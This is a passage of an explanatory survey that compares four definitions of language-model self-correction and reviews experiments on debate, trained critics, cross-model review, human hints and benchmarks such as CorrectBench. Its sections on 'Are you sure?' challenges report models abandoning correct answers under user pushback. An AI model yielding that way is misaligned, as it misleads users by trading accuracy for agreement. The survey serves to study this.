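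| Twice, in the original conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New conversation, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| New conversation, with the text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

A review in a new conversation with only the text was significantly better than a second review in the original conversation, but not significantly better than a single review in the original conversation. The first version of the paper had reported an advantage over all three alternatives. Song later excluded one of the three single-review runs because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The advantage over all three alternatives is significant only if that run is included.

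Claude reviewed in Korean in the original conversation and in English in the new ones, but the matching program searched for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings in English. The experiment also measured only whether Claude found errors, not whether it could fix them.

Still, the difference between one review in the old conversation and one in a new conversation is small compared with the large gaps in Self-Correction Bench. This is consistent with the idea that explicitly asking a model for a review removes much of its disadvantage in judging its own words.

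### Copies in debate

Debate adds more conversations and lets them influence each other. Huang and colleagues ran a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5. The first round used six responses per problem and scored 83.2% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over six independent responses scored 85.3%.

Debate had looked better than voting because the baseline vote used half as many responses. The original debate experiment, by Du and colleagues, used 100 problems and compared a debate among three agents with a vote over three responses. In Huang and colleagues' run on the full test set, a vote over three responses scored 82.5%, slightly below debate.

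Huang and colleagues call debate a way to reach "consistency" across several answers, not a form of correction. If two copies answer 18 and a third answers 24, the third may switch to 18 after reading the others, even if no copy has found a mistake in its reasoning. This is in effect a vote, except that a model decides how much weight each answer gets. Huang and colleagues argue that an experiment meant to show that debate corrects reasoning should exclude the effect of selecting among several answers. One way would be to use only problems that every copy initially gets wrong, and compare debate with fresh attempts at them.

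Kamoi and colleagues define cross-model correction as correction by a model other than the one that gave the first answer, but their examples include Du and colleagues' debate, in which the participants were copies of one model.

Labels also affect how models respond in debate. Song cites a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, who removed the markers that told each participant which answers were its own. For one model, the gap between its tendency to adopt another participant's answer and its tendency to keep its own shrank from 0.608 to 0.024. The model had been responding partly to who gave an answer, even though an answer's source doesn't show whether it is right.

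### Training a critic

A critic trained to find errors can contribute something that copies of the original model lack. REFINER's small critic, for example, learned from 20,000 to 30,000 artificial examples. Kamoi and colleagues remark that such small critics can be viewed as external tools. The comparison fits REFINER well because GPT-3.5 received a result it had not produced and had to either use or disregard it, as it would with a code interpreter's output.

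The line between external feedback and self-correction is less clear when one model learns to answer, critique and revise. For SelFee, a 2023 method, researchers trained Llama models on ChatGPT's answers, feedback and revisions. The trained model then writes its own first answer, critique and revision, with no second model involved. But its ability to criticise came largely from ChatGPT.

Newer methods train critics on the results of their advice. In CTRL, from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model first learns from critiques written with access to the results of running code. Reinforcement learning then rewards critiques that lead another model to write a program that passes its tests. This training doesn't require human-written example critiques, but it still depends on an interpreter and tests.

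*Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) trains the answering model along with the critic. During training, an oracle gives the first proposal a score *S* between 0 and 1. The critic earns 1 − *S* if it calls for a revision and *S* if it lets the proposal stand. If the critic calls for a revision, the answering model writes one and chooses which version to submit, earning

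- *S* for keeping the first proposal;
- *S*′, the oracle's score for the revision, for changing it.

If the first proposal scores 0.2 and the revision scores 0.7, for example, the critic does better by objecting and the answering model does better by accepting the change. If the revision scores only 0.1, the critic is still right to object, but the answering model should keep its first proposal. This trains the answering model not to follow every criticism, which is useful when critics raise false alarms.

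### Whose improvement is it?

When a trained critic finds an error and another model fixes it, the improvement comes from both models. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tries to assign credit more precisely for tasks whose answers no program can check. The paper points out that a particular model may be unable to act on an accurate critique, and that a better final answer doesn't prove the critique helped, since the model might have improved for another reason. The critic therefore earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the answering model follows its advice, and the targeted aspect of the answer improves.

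Researchers can also separate the contributions by changing one part at a time. In Tao, Peng and colleagues' experiment, training only the test writer raised the repair agent's success rate by 6.8 points. The repair agent did not change, so the gain doesn't show that it became better at finding its own mistakes.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* also trains the answering model on successful revisions, so removing the critic after training would show what that model has learned. If it then finds and corrects a similar weakness without the critic, the correction is its own in the same sense as the corrections of a model trained with SCoRe, although both models needed outside help to learn.

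Training may also make later corrections unnecessary. *ProCrit* (2026) describes a system for detecting sarcasm in combinations of text and images, in which one model learns to write drafts and to revise them with a critic's feedback. According to the paper, practice at revision also improves the drafts, because the same weights produce both. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on longer reasoning. As the drafts get better, the gain from revision may shrink, so a small gain doesn't mean the critic contributed little during training.

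### A different model

A model from another company may notice errors that the first model tends to miss, but it may also just be a better reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 150 planted errors to compare new conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given only the text, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0%, Claude 28.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%. None of the other models differed significantly from Claude.

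Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. In one run they found 85 between them, of which only 35 were found by both. One review by each model together covered 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude, a significant difference.

But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 texts where the two could be compared, the GPT-5.4 reviews covered 52.4% and the mixed pair covered 56.6%, a difference that was not significant. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a different reviewer from that of a more capable one. The mixed pair's result was also the best of several possible pairings of runs, which ranged from 44.7% to 56.7%.

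Changing the model seems to affect which errors a reviewer finds more than changing the conversation does. Song measured overlap as the number of errors in both reviews divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 59.9% between Claude's reviews in the old and new conversations, 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This supports treating another model as more distant than a new conversation, although some of the difference may come from how many errors each model finds.

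A different model also has different gaps in its knowledge. An automatic classification attributed about 9% of the other models' false alarms to such gaps. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool in Claude's text didn't exist.

### Templates from a stronger model

A stronger model used to criticise an answer could often answer the question itself, so an experiment with a stronger critic should also report how well that critic does alone. The case for using the stronger model only as a helper is strongest when its help can be reused with little extra compute, as with the task descriptions in *Beyond Output Critique*.

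Each description, or template, lists a problem's variables, constraints and general structure. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B each revised their answers using either their own template alone or their own template plus one from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows accuracy after one revision.

| Task and model | First answer | Own template | With GPT-4o-mini's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, Llama | 19.4% | 64.3% | 100% |
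| Game of 24, Qwen | 8.2% | 11.2% | 41.8% |
| Sorting words, Qwen | 13.8% | 66.3% | 48.8% |
| Average of five tasks, Llama | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Average of five tasks, Qwen | 11% | 22% | 28% |

GPT-4o-mini was hardly stronger than Llama on these tasks, since its first answers averaged 30%. On the Game of 24, it reached 87.8% after revising with its own template, less than Llama reached with the borrowed one. So the gain can't come simply from a better model supplying the answers. The borrowed template also isn't always better, as Qwen's word-sorting results show.

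The choice of template brought in further outside information. The researchers picked one at random from cases in which GPT-4o-mini had successfully corrected its answer, and they needed to know the right answers to identify those cases. They then reused the template across the smaller models, though it could not reveal the answer to each new problem.

On the second view, the comparison with Llama's and Qwen's first answers is unfair, because the first prompt could have included a reusable description of the task. A supporter of the fourth view could store the template with the model and call the result self-correction. But then the system could also use the template before its first answer, which might leave much less to correct.

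## Hints and corrections from people

GPT-4o-mini's template described a type of problem but contained no feedback on a specific answer. A person who has read the answer can say a lot about it or almost nothing. The table lists six comments a user might make about the faulty median function, starting with the least informative.

| Message | First view: from outside the model? | Second view: new at the correction step? | Third view: reliable? | Fourth view: from outside the agent? |
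|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please review your function", after every answer | No | No | Makes no claim | Only if a person types it |
| "Are you sure?", after every answer | No | No | Makes no claim | Only if a person types it |
| "Wrong, try again", only after mistakes | Yes | Yes | If the person is | Yes |
| "The mistake is in the last line" | Yes | Yes | If the person is | Yes |
| "For even lengths, you return only the upper middle value" | Yes | Yes | If the person is | Yes |
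| The corrected function | Yes | Not if the person already had it | If the person is | Yes |

Under the first view, a request to review is not external feedback because it is a fixed prompt. The same applies to "Are you sure?", even though it sounds like a comment on one answer. The entries for the second view are based on Kamoi and colleagues' rule about timing. Kamoi and colleagues' own list is stricter and includes all human feedback as oracle information.

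### When "try again" is a verdict

The words "try again" don't show by themselves whether an answer is right, so the information they carry depends on when the user sends them. If the user sends them after every wrong answer and never after a right one, the model can infer that its answer is wrong when it receives them and right when it doesn't. If the user sends them after every answer, the model learns nothing about whether its answer is right.

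Suppose a share *a* of a model's answers are right, and the user sends the message after a wrong answer with probability *w* and after a right one with probability *s*. Then

probability that the answer is wrong, given the message = (1 − *a*)*w* / ((1 − *a*)*w* + *as*).

If a model is right 80% of the time, each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. A message that follows every answer leaves that chance at 20%. A message that follows only wrong answers raises it to 100%. If a user questions 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, being questioned raises it to 60%.

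Most real users probably express doubt more often when an answer is wrong, so a model that treats doubt as some evidence of a mistake may be responding sensibly. If an experimenter expresses the same doubt after every answer, the doubt is no longer evidence of a mistake, but nothing in the message indicates this.

### Doubt after every answer

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models' answers on seven classification tasks, which included spotting logical fallacies and answering legal questions. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. It fell by 8.1 points when the challenge was "Are you sure?" and by 22.9 when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?" Saying that a teacher had called the answer wrong lowered accuracy about as much as open disagreement did.

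All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But about 88% of its first answers were right, so its accuracy still fell by 6.4 percentage points.

Laban and colleagues describe the user's challenges as external feedback. On the first view they are not, because the user challenges every answer, so a challenge gives no information about any particular one. The experiment would then be a test of intrinsic self-correction, like those of Huang and colleagues, in which a fixed prompt also led models to abandon correct answers.

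Newer models still have this problem, to varying degrees. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They followed each first answer with "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. The table shows how many answers were right.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
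| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When told "You are wrong!", Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced 93 of its 131 right answers with wrong ones and corrected only 11 of its 69 mistakes. GPT-5.2 changed more right answers to wrong ones after the milder question (72) than after "You are wrong!" (30). How a model responds to one wording is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to another.

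On the third view, a person who always says "You are wrong!" is a sound but useless verifier, because they also reject every right answer.

### "Try again" only after mistakes

Accurate feedback on whether an answer is right should help more, but a model can still repeat the same wrong answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, told models to try again after each wrong answer and ended the conversation after a right one. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded single answers to mathematics problems. In about 70% of the cases it failed, the model gave exactly the same answer five times in a row.

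Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, which concentrates a model's output on a few likely answers. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time regardless of what it has been told, two attempts will match at least 81% of the time. They trained the model on conversations that included "try again", with a penalty for repetition and a smaller reward for later successes. This raised its success rate over several turns by up to 14% compared with ordinary training. Unlike a model trained with SCoRe, theirs still needed an outside check during use, because a program compared each answer with the key to decide whether to send "try again".

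Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, reached a less favourable conclusion with the same small model on GSM8K. After each mistake, their program told the model that its answer was incorrect or in the wrong form, and to reflect and try again. A model with ordinary training did about as well with up to eight such turns as with eight independent attempts. Training on these conversations gave no clear advantage when the model had several turns, and two of the three training methods clearly made single answers worse.

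In principle, the conversation should do better than independent attempts, because it shows the model which answers to avoid. The near-tie suggests that the model made little use of this information. However, Liu, Song and colleagues report testing at temperature 0, where independent attempts would be almost identical. If both methods used that setting, the near-tie is a worse result for "try again", because it means that up to seven more turns added little to a single answer.

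### Pointing to the mistake

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested whether a model does better when someone else finds the mistake (*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, 2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle. For four of these, at least three people marked the first faulty step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked the solutions for the fifth kind, which involved closing brackets in the right order.

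Models were much worse than people at finding the faulty step. GPT-4 did best of the models, but it found the faulty step, or correctly said there was none, in only 52.9% of cases.

To test correction, Tyen and colleagues kept the steps before the mistake and had PaLM 2 write a different step in its place, then finish the solution. For comparison, they did the same from a randomly chosen step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
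|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Even when the model was given the true location of a mistake, revising could turn a right answer into a wrong one, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. In one example, PaLM 2 left a word out of its list in step four but still put all the words in the right order at the end.

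The location clearly helped, but the paper's title overstates the correction, since PaLM 2 still failed to fix at least 56% of its wrong answers on every puzzle. A program used the location to choose where PaLM 2 should restart, so the human information affected the answer without appearing in a message to the model. A definition of external feedback that covers only messages would miss this, as it would miss the stop rule.

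Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main obstacle to self-correction. Tao, Friedland and colleagues' results suggest that fixing them can be just as hard, since GPT-4o did no better than guessing when correcting multiple-choice answers already identified as wrong. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to locate the error in a student's solution, even with a correct solution for comparison.

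### Explaining the mistake

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson and colleagues compared programmers' explanations of faults in GPT-4's code with GPT-4's own. They took 40 faulty programs that GPT-4 had written. For each program, they collected two pieces of feedback from a group of 16 programmers and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each piece of feedback.

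GPT-4's repairs passed all the tests 33.3% of the time when it used its own feedback and 52.6% of the time when it used the programmers' feedback. On competition problems, the hardest group, the success rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. Every program in the comparison was known to be faulty under both conditions, so knowing that a program was faulty can't explain the difference.

The programmers' explanations were more accurate than GPT-4's. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 pieces of feedback to be obviously wrong, but only 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers also said when they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of their comments contained more than one line of code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying their repairs.

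Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared several levels of hint. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in good answers to difficult questions. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that the command would delete every account. Gemini then wrote three hints for each error, in the role of a user. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, fixed the error when they revised the answer, as judged by a stronger model.

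| Hint | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each level of detail helped, and the weaker model gained more. Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the errors without a hint, perhaps because planted errors are easier to correct than a model's own, as they were in Tsui's experiments.

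Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used comments real users made in conversations with chatbots. With these comments, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the problems, up from 70%, and Qwen3-8B resolved 53%, up from 26%. These figures are less certain, because the judging model agreed with human annotators only a little more than chance.

They first removed comments that expressed a personal preference. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong, and the comment only adds a requirement.

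Experiments that rely on a model to compare answers may underestimate how much people's feedback helps. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real conversations in which only the revision made with the user's comment solved the problem. A judging model preferred that revision in 34% of them for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. The revisions made without the comment tended to change style more than content, and a judging model that had also failed to detect the problem may have favored those changes.

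### When good feedback doesn't help

Feedback can be external on all four views, detailed and correct, and still fail because the model can't act on it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Feedback Friction* by giving GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer to each problem and, where one existed, a full solution. GPT-4.1 mini then explained each mistake without revealing the answer, and the model being tested tried again, up to ten times. The explanations came from a model instead of a person, but few human tutors would have better information.

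On nine sets of problems, every model levelled off below the accuracy it could have reached by using all the good feedback. Even the best models, including two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell about 15 to 25 points short on AIME, a mathematics competition. The explanations still helped much more than being told only that the answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with them, 26.7 points more than when it read only "The answer is wrong!".

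Llama 4 Maverick also reached only 85.9% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, when it was told only whether its answers were right. Trying each remaining option in turn would have brought it to 100% after three retries. On other multiple-choice questions, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues noticed that models often kept choosing the same one or two options however many times they were told these were wrong. When they sampled 25 answers and discarded those the model had already given, accuracy improved but remained below the target.

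Another model, o4-mini, sorted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remaining failures by cause. In each of the four problem sets it examined, it attributed at most 31% of failures to poor feedback and 63% to 100% to "feedback resistance". Feedback resistance may combine two problems, because a model that ignores a hint and one that understands it but can't do the work both give a wrong answer. The researchers found no link between these failures and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps.

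In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, programs reported every violation of a text's requirements. Jiang, Liu and colleagues also checked whether success varied so widely only because some models wrote better first drafts. They had pairs of models revise the same drafts on 240 tasks that required an exact word count. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76% to 85% of the time, while three other models with 9 to 14 billion parameters succeeded 8% to 34% of the time. The difference therefore came from how the models revised.

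Some models hardly responded to the numbers in the feedback. When Qwen3 30B-A3B received automated requests for changes ranging from 10 words fewer to 20 words more, the median change in length was zero. Failing models also often returned an earlier draft word for word. Removing the earlier conversation affected how often they stopped repeating drafts, but didn't reliably raise their final success.

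Not all language models have this weakness. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 99.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly all of them, so the strongest models can follow exact feedback almost perfectly when adjusting a text. But these tasks need little reasoning, whereas a hint about a hard mathematics problem leaves the model much more to work out.

Whether feedback helps a model can also depend on its content. In *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) had a model revise its code for two real software bugs ten times without outside help. By then, it had settled on a faulty solution. They then continued from that solution with different kinds of feedback, in five separate runs for each bug. The table gives the average share of hidden tests that the code passed.

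| Feedback | File-size formatting bug | File-pattern bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| Generic | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| Mismatched | 13.7% | 40.0% |
| Report of the error | 46.9% | 52.0% |
| Diagnosis of the cause | Not tested | 100% |

After generic feedback, the model changed its code considerably, but the code passed no more tests. On the file-pattern bug, the error report led to a complete repair in some runs and worse code in others, while the diagnosis worked in all five runs.

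This contrasts with the experiments on placebos and mismatched feedback for small code models and robot controllers, where the content of the feedback often made little difference. The way Wu and colleagues chose their bugs may partly explain the difference. They looked for cases in which the model was stuck and also checked whether targeted feedback produced an informative contrast. The results show that a diagnosis can get a model unstuck when generic encouragement fails, but they don't show how often this happens.

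## Which published results count under each definition

One way to compare the four definitions is to turn each into a yes-or-no question:

- *Source rule* (first view): after the first answer, did everything that affected the result come from the model, apart from prompts that stay the same for every question?
- *Information rule* (second view): did the same model have all the information it could have used for its first answer, and would any extra information be available in real use?
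- *Reliability rule* (third view): did the check that decided which answers to keep accept most right answers and very few wrong ones?
- *System rule* (fourth view): did everything that affected the result come from the system people would use, including its tools and what the model learned in training?

A yes means that the procedure qualifies, even if it didn't work, so the table shows separately whether scores rose.

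| Result | Did scores rise? | Source rule | Information rule | Reliability rule | System rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Yes, except on mathematics | Yes: own critiques | No on at least three of seven tasks: weak first prompts | No: missed most errors in mathematics | Yes: model only |
| RCI on reasoning questions | Yes | No: label ended the loop | No: users have no label | Yes: label is always right | No: label came from outside |
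| Reflexion on HotpotQA | Yes | No: label triggered retries | No: users have no label | Yes: exact match accepts few wrong answers | No: label came from outside |
| Reflexion on code | Yes | No: interpreter and hidden tests | No: users have no hidden tests | Yes: hidden tests triggered repairs | No: hidden tests came from outside |
| Self-Debug on TransCoder | Yes | No: interpreter | Yes: first prompt had the tests | Yes: the tests defined success | Yes: interpreter is a tool |
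| CRITIC with search | Yes | No: search | Only if the first attempt could search | No: web pages can be wrong | Yes: search is a tool |
| CRITIC without search | For one of two models | Yes: own evidence | Yes: nothing new | No: relied on the model's memory | Yes: model only |
| Chain-of-Verification | Yes | Yes: own questions and answers | Yes: nothing new | No: about 30% of checks wrong | Yes: model only |
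| RARR | On one of two question types | No: search | No: first attempt had no search | No: web pages can be wrong | Yes: search is a tool |
| SCoRe | Yes | Yes: no feedback in use | Yes: training covered both answers | No: most errors remained | Yes: training is included |
| Debate among copies | Yes, but less than with voting | Yes, if the copies are one model | Yes, if the copies are one model | No: copies can agree on a wrong answer | Yes: copies are included |
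| Debugging with self-written tests | Rarely | No: interpreter | Yes: only the run is new | No: many wrong expected values | Yes: interpreter is a tool |
| Stav and colleagues, satisfiability | Yes | Yes: own check | Yes, except for advice to check each clause | Clearly only for Gemini 3 Pro, which ended with no errors | Yes: model only |

### The facts that change a verdict

The classification of RCI and Reflexion on HotpotQA depends on the answer key. The key makes their checks reliable, but it also makes both methods fail the other three rules. RCI passes the source rule when run without the key, but its accuracy usually fell in those runs.

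Kamoi and colleagues classify Reflexion's code experiment as fair because an interpreter provides the feedback. But Chen, Tao and colleagues later reported that hidden tests determined when a repair began, so the experiment fails both the information rule and the system rule.

Self-Debug and debugging with self-written tests get different classifications only under the reliability rule, because the task provided the expected values in Self-Debug, while the model wrote them in the other experiment.

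Under the information rule, CRITIC's corrections pass when the model used search to write its first answer and fail when it answered from memory. RARR's corrections all fail because the first answers were written without search.

Only Gemini 3 Pro's result on satisfiability comes close to meeting all four rules. The model got 97% of the formulas right on its first attempt, so it had only seven left to correct.

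### Self-Refine, task by task

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, allowed up to four rounds of critique and revision. They report an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. This average combines very different measures, as GPT-4's results show:

| Task | What the score measures | First answer | After revision | Information rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
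| Reversing a review's sentiment | Share of comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 | No: some examples showed too mild a change |
| Replying in a conversation | Share of comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 | No: first prompt described a dull reply |
| Inventing acronyms | Share of comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 | Only if the first prompt gave the same criteria |
| Making code readable | Share of variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 | Doubtful |
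| Making code faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 | Doubtful |
| Writing sentences from given concepts | Share of concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 | No: first prompt did not clearly require them all |
| Solving mathematics problems | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 | Almost no gain to explain |

The two coding tasks are doubtful because Kamoi and colleagues list coding among the tasks with weak first prompts.

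When a judge picked the better of GPT-4's first and revised replies, the revised reply won 74.6% of the time and the first reply won 25.4%. A small but consistent improvement could produce the same 49.2-point difference, so the difference doesn't measure how much better the replies became.

Three tasks have scores that don't depend on a judge: code optimization, concept coverage and mathematics. Revision raises scores on these tasks by about 9 points, averaged over GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The average gain is about 3.5 points without concept coverage, where a better first prompt removed the benefit of revision.

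Madaan and colleagues also compared revised outputs with four fresh attempts by ChatGPT, and human judges still preferred the revised output to all four. This is some evidence that extra attempts don't explain the gain. But if the feedback prompt described the task better than the first prompt did, the fresh attempts lacked that description as well as the feedback. In another test, ChatGPT scored 43.2 on reversing sentiment with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without any. Feedback clearly mattered there, perhaps partly because it told the model what the goal was.

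On mathematics, all the outputs pass the source rule, but the critiques were nearly useless. ChatGPT wrote that everything looked good for 94% of its solutions, although only 74.8% were right, so it missed at least three quarters of its errors. When only the answers that an answer key marked wrong were revised, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, ChatGPT 1.4 and GPT-4 0.7. That version fails the source rule for the same reason RCI does.

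Madaan and colleagues also tested a variant in which the small model Vicuna-13B wrote the first solutions and ChatGPT criticised and revised them. The share of problems solved rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. This isn't self-correction by Vicuna under the source rule, because ChatGPT did the correcting, even though the result appears in a paper on self-refinement.

### Why Chain-of-Verification passes more rules

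*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) used Llama 65B, an early open model, for every step and gave it no tools. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them and then writes a final version. In one example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and it leaves her out of the final list.

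This works because each item in a list can be checked without solving the whole task again. On questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. Llama knew more than its lists showed, so it could improve them without outside help.

The model also has to answer the verification questions without copying its draft. In the simplest version, it wrote and answered them in one prompt that included the draft, and precision, the share of listed names that were right, rose from 0.17 to 0.29. When it answered them in a separate prompt that contained only the questions, precision reached 0.36. In a test on harder lists, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions.

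| Task | Measure | First answer | Best version of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace | Precision | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories | Precision | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Questions with several short answers | F1 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Biographies | Share of facts supported | 55.9% | 71.4% |

Much of the improvement comes from deleting items. In the lists of people, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small, though it is more than a third of the right names. In the biographies, unsupported facts fell from roughly seven to three or four, while supported facts stayed at about nine. On the questions with several short answers, the share of right answers found also rose, from 0.38 to 0.46, so deletion can't explain the whole benefit.

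Chain-of-Verification fails the reliability rule because a 70% success rate on individual questions leaves many errors. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, the model may confirm its own wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. The biography results fit this warning, since Llama with Chain-of-Verification did worse than the search-based PerplexityAI on very rare facts, although it scored higher overall (71.4% to 61.6%).

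Adding search to the verification step would probably help, as Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest. The method would then fail the source rule, and it would also fail the information rule unless the model could search before writing its draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't compare the method with resampling, for example by keeping only names that appear in several independent lists.

Kamoi and colleagues regard tasks like these as exceptions. In a mathematical solution, for instance, each step may depend on the previous ones, so checking the steps separately can miss an important mistake.

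### How the same papers support opposite headlines

Under the source rule, "models cannot self-correct" is a fair summary of the 2023 experiments on reasoning, because RCI lowered most scores when it was run without its answer key and Self-Refine barely changed scores on mathematics.

Under the system rule, it is also fair to say that models self-correct well, since Self-Debug and CRITIC with search both raised scores. Huang and colleagues cite both methods as evidence that external feedback is useful. They agree that the corrections happened, but don't call them intrinsic.

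The survey by Kamoi and colleagues can also be cited both for and against self-correction. They found no convincing evidence that models could generally correct themselves using feedback from prompting alone, but concluded that correction works well with reliable external feedback and that extensive fine-tuning makes it possible.

Headlines also often omit a claim's limits. Huang and colleagues limit theirs with the words "reasoning" and "yet" in the title, and they say that models may be better at judging whether a reply is inappropriate than whether an argument is sound. Their result doesn't contradict Chain-of-Verification, which mostly checks facts, or the 2026 results on satisfiability, which come from newer models on a task that is easy to check.

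A better headline would name the task, the models and the help they received. "GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on reasoning questions after revising without feedback" and "GPT-4 translated more programs correctly after seeing test results" can both be true, and readers can understand them without knowing which definition the writer prefers.

### CorrectBench under other definitions

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) introduces CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods. It sorts them into *intrinsic* methods, *external* methods that use resources such as search, and *fine-tuned* methods. The main experiments cover nine models and seven sets of about 100 questions each. The paper concludes that models can correct themselves, with the largest gains on difficult questions, and that external methods generally help more than intrinsic ones.

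The table gives the average change from the baseline in percentage points. AQuA is another set of mathematics problems, and RATT is a method that combines drafts with search results.

| Method and CorrectBench's group | HotpotQA | CommonSenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 80.8% | 80.0% | 18.6% | 86.5% | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| RCI (intrinsic) | −1.1 | −3.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +5.9 | −0.2 |
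| Chain-of-Verification (intrinsic) | +2.3 | −1.4 | +18.9 | +5.8 | +9.9 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refine (intrinsic) | +4.7 | +1.1 | +22.1 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +6.7 |
| Reflexion without tools (intrinsic) | −11.2 | −16.1 | +0.7 | −18.8 | −12.9 | −10.1 |
| Reflexion with tools (external) | +7.2 | +2.3 | +8.3 | +3.4 | +7.0 | +6.2 |
| RARR (external) | +4.7 | +0.6 | +18.3 | +2.5 | +5.6 | +7.7 |
| RATT (external) | −1.2 | +0.9 | +7.3 | +1.6 | +6.8 | +5.6 |

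The table leaves out CRITIC because its published results conflict. The summary reports a 9-point loss on GSM8K, but the results for individual models average to almost no change. The table also leaves out HumanEval, the seventh set, on which CorrectBench did not test Reflexion.

Reflexion without tools may not belong in the intrinsic group. Its printed prompt includes the message that the model was "unsuccessful in answering the question", and a sample run ends with the message that the answer is correct. The method fails the source rule if an answer key determines these messages. It passes if the model receives the first message after every attempt, but then that message is false whenever the answer was right.

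Moving this one method changes the comparison between the groups. With it, the average gain of the external methods in the table is higher than that of the intrinsic methods on all six question sets. Without it, the intrinsic methods do better on three of the six:

| Average change in points | HotpotQA | CommonSenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
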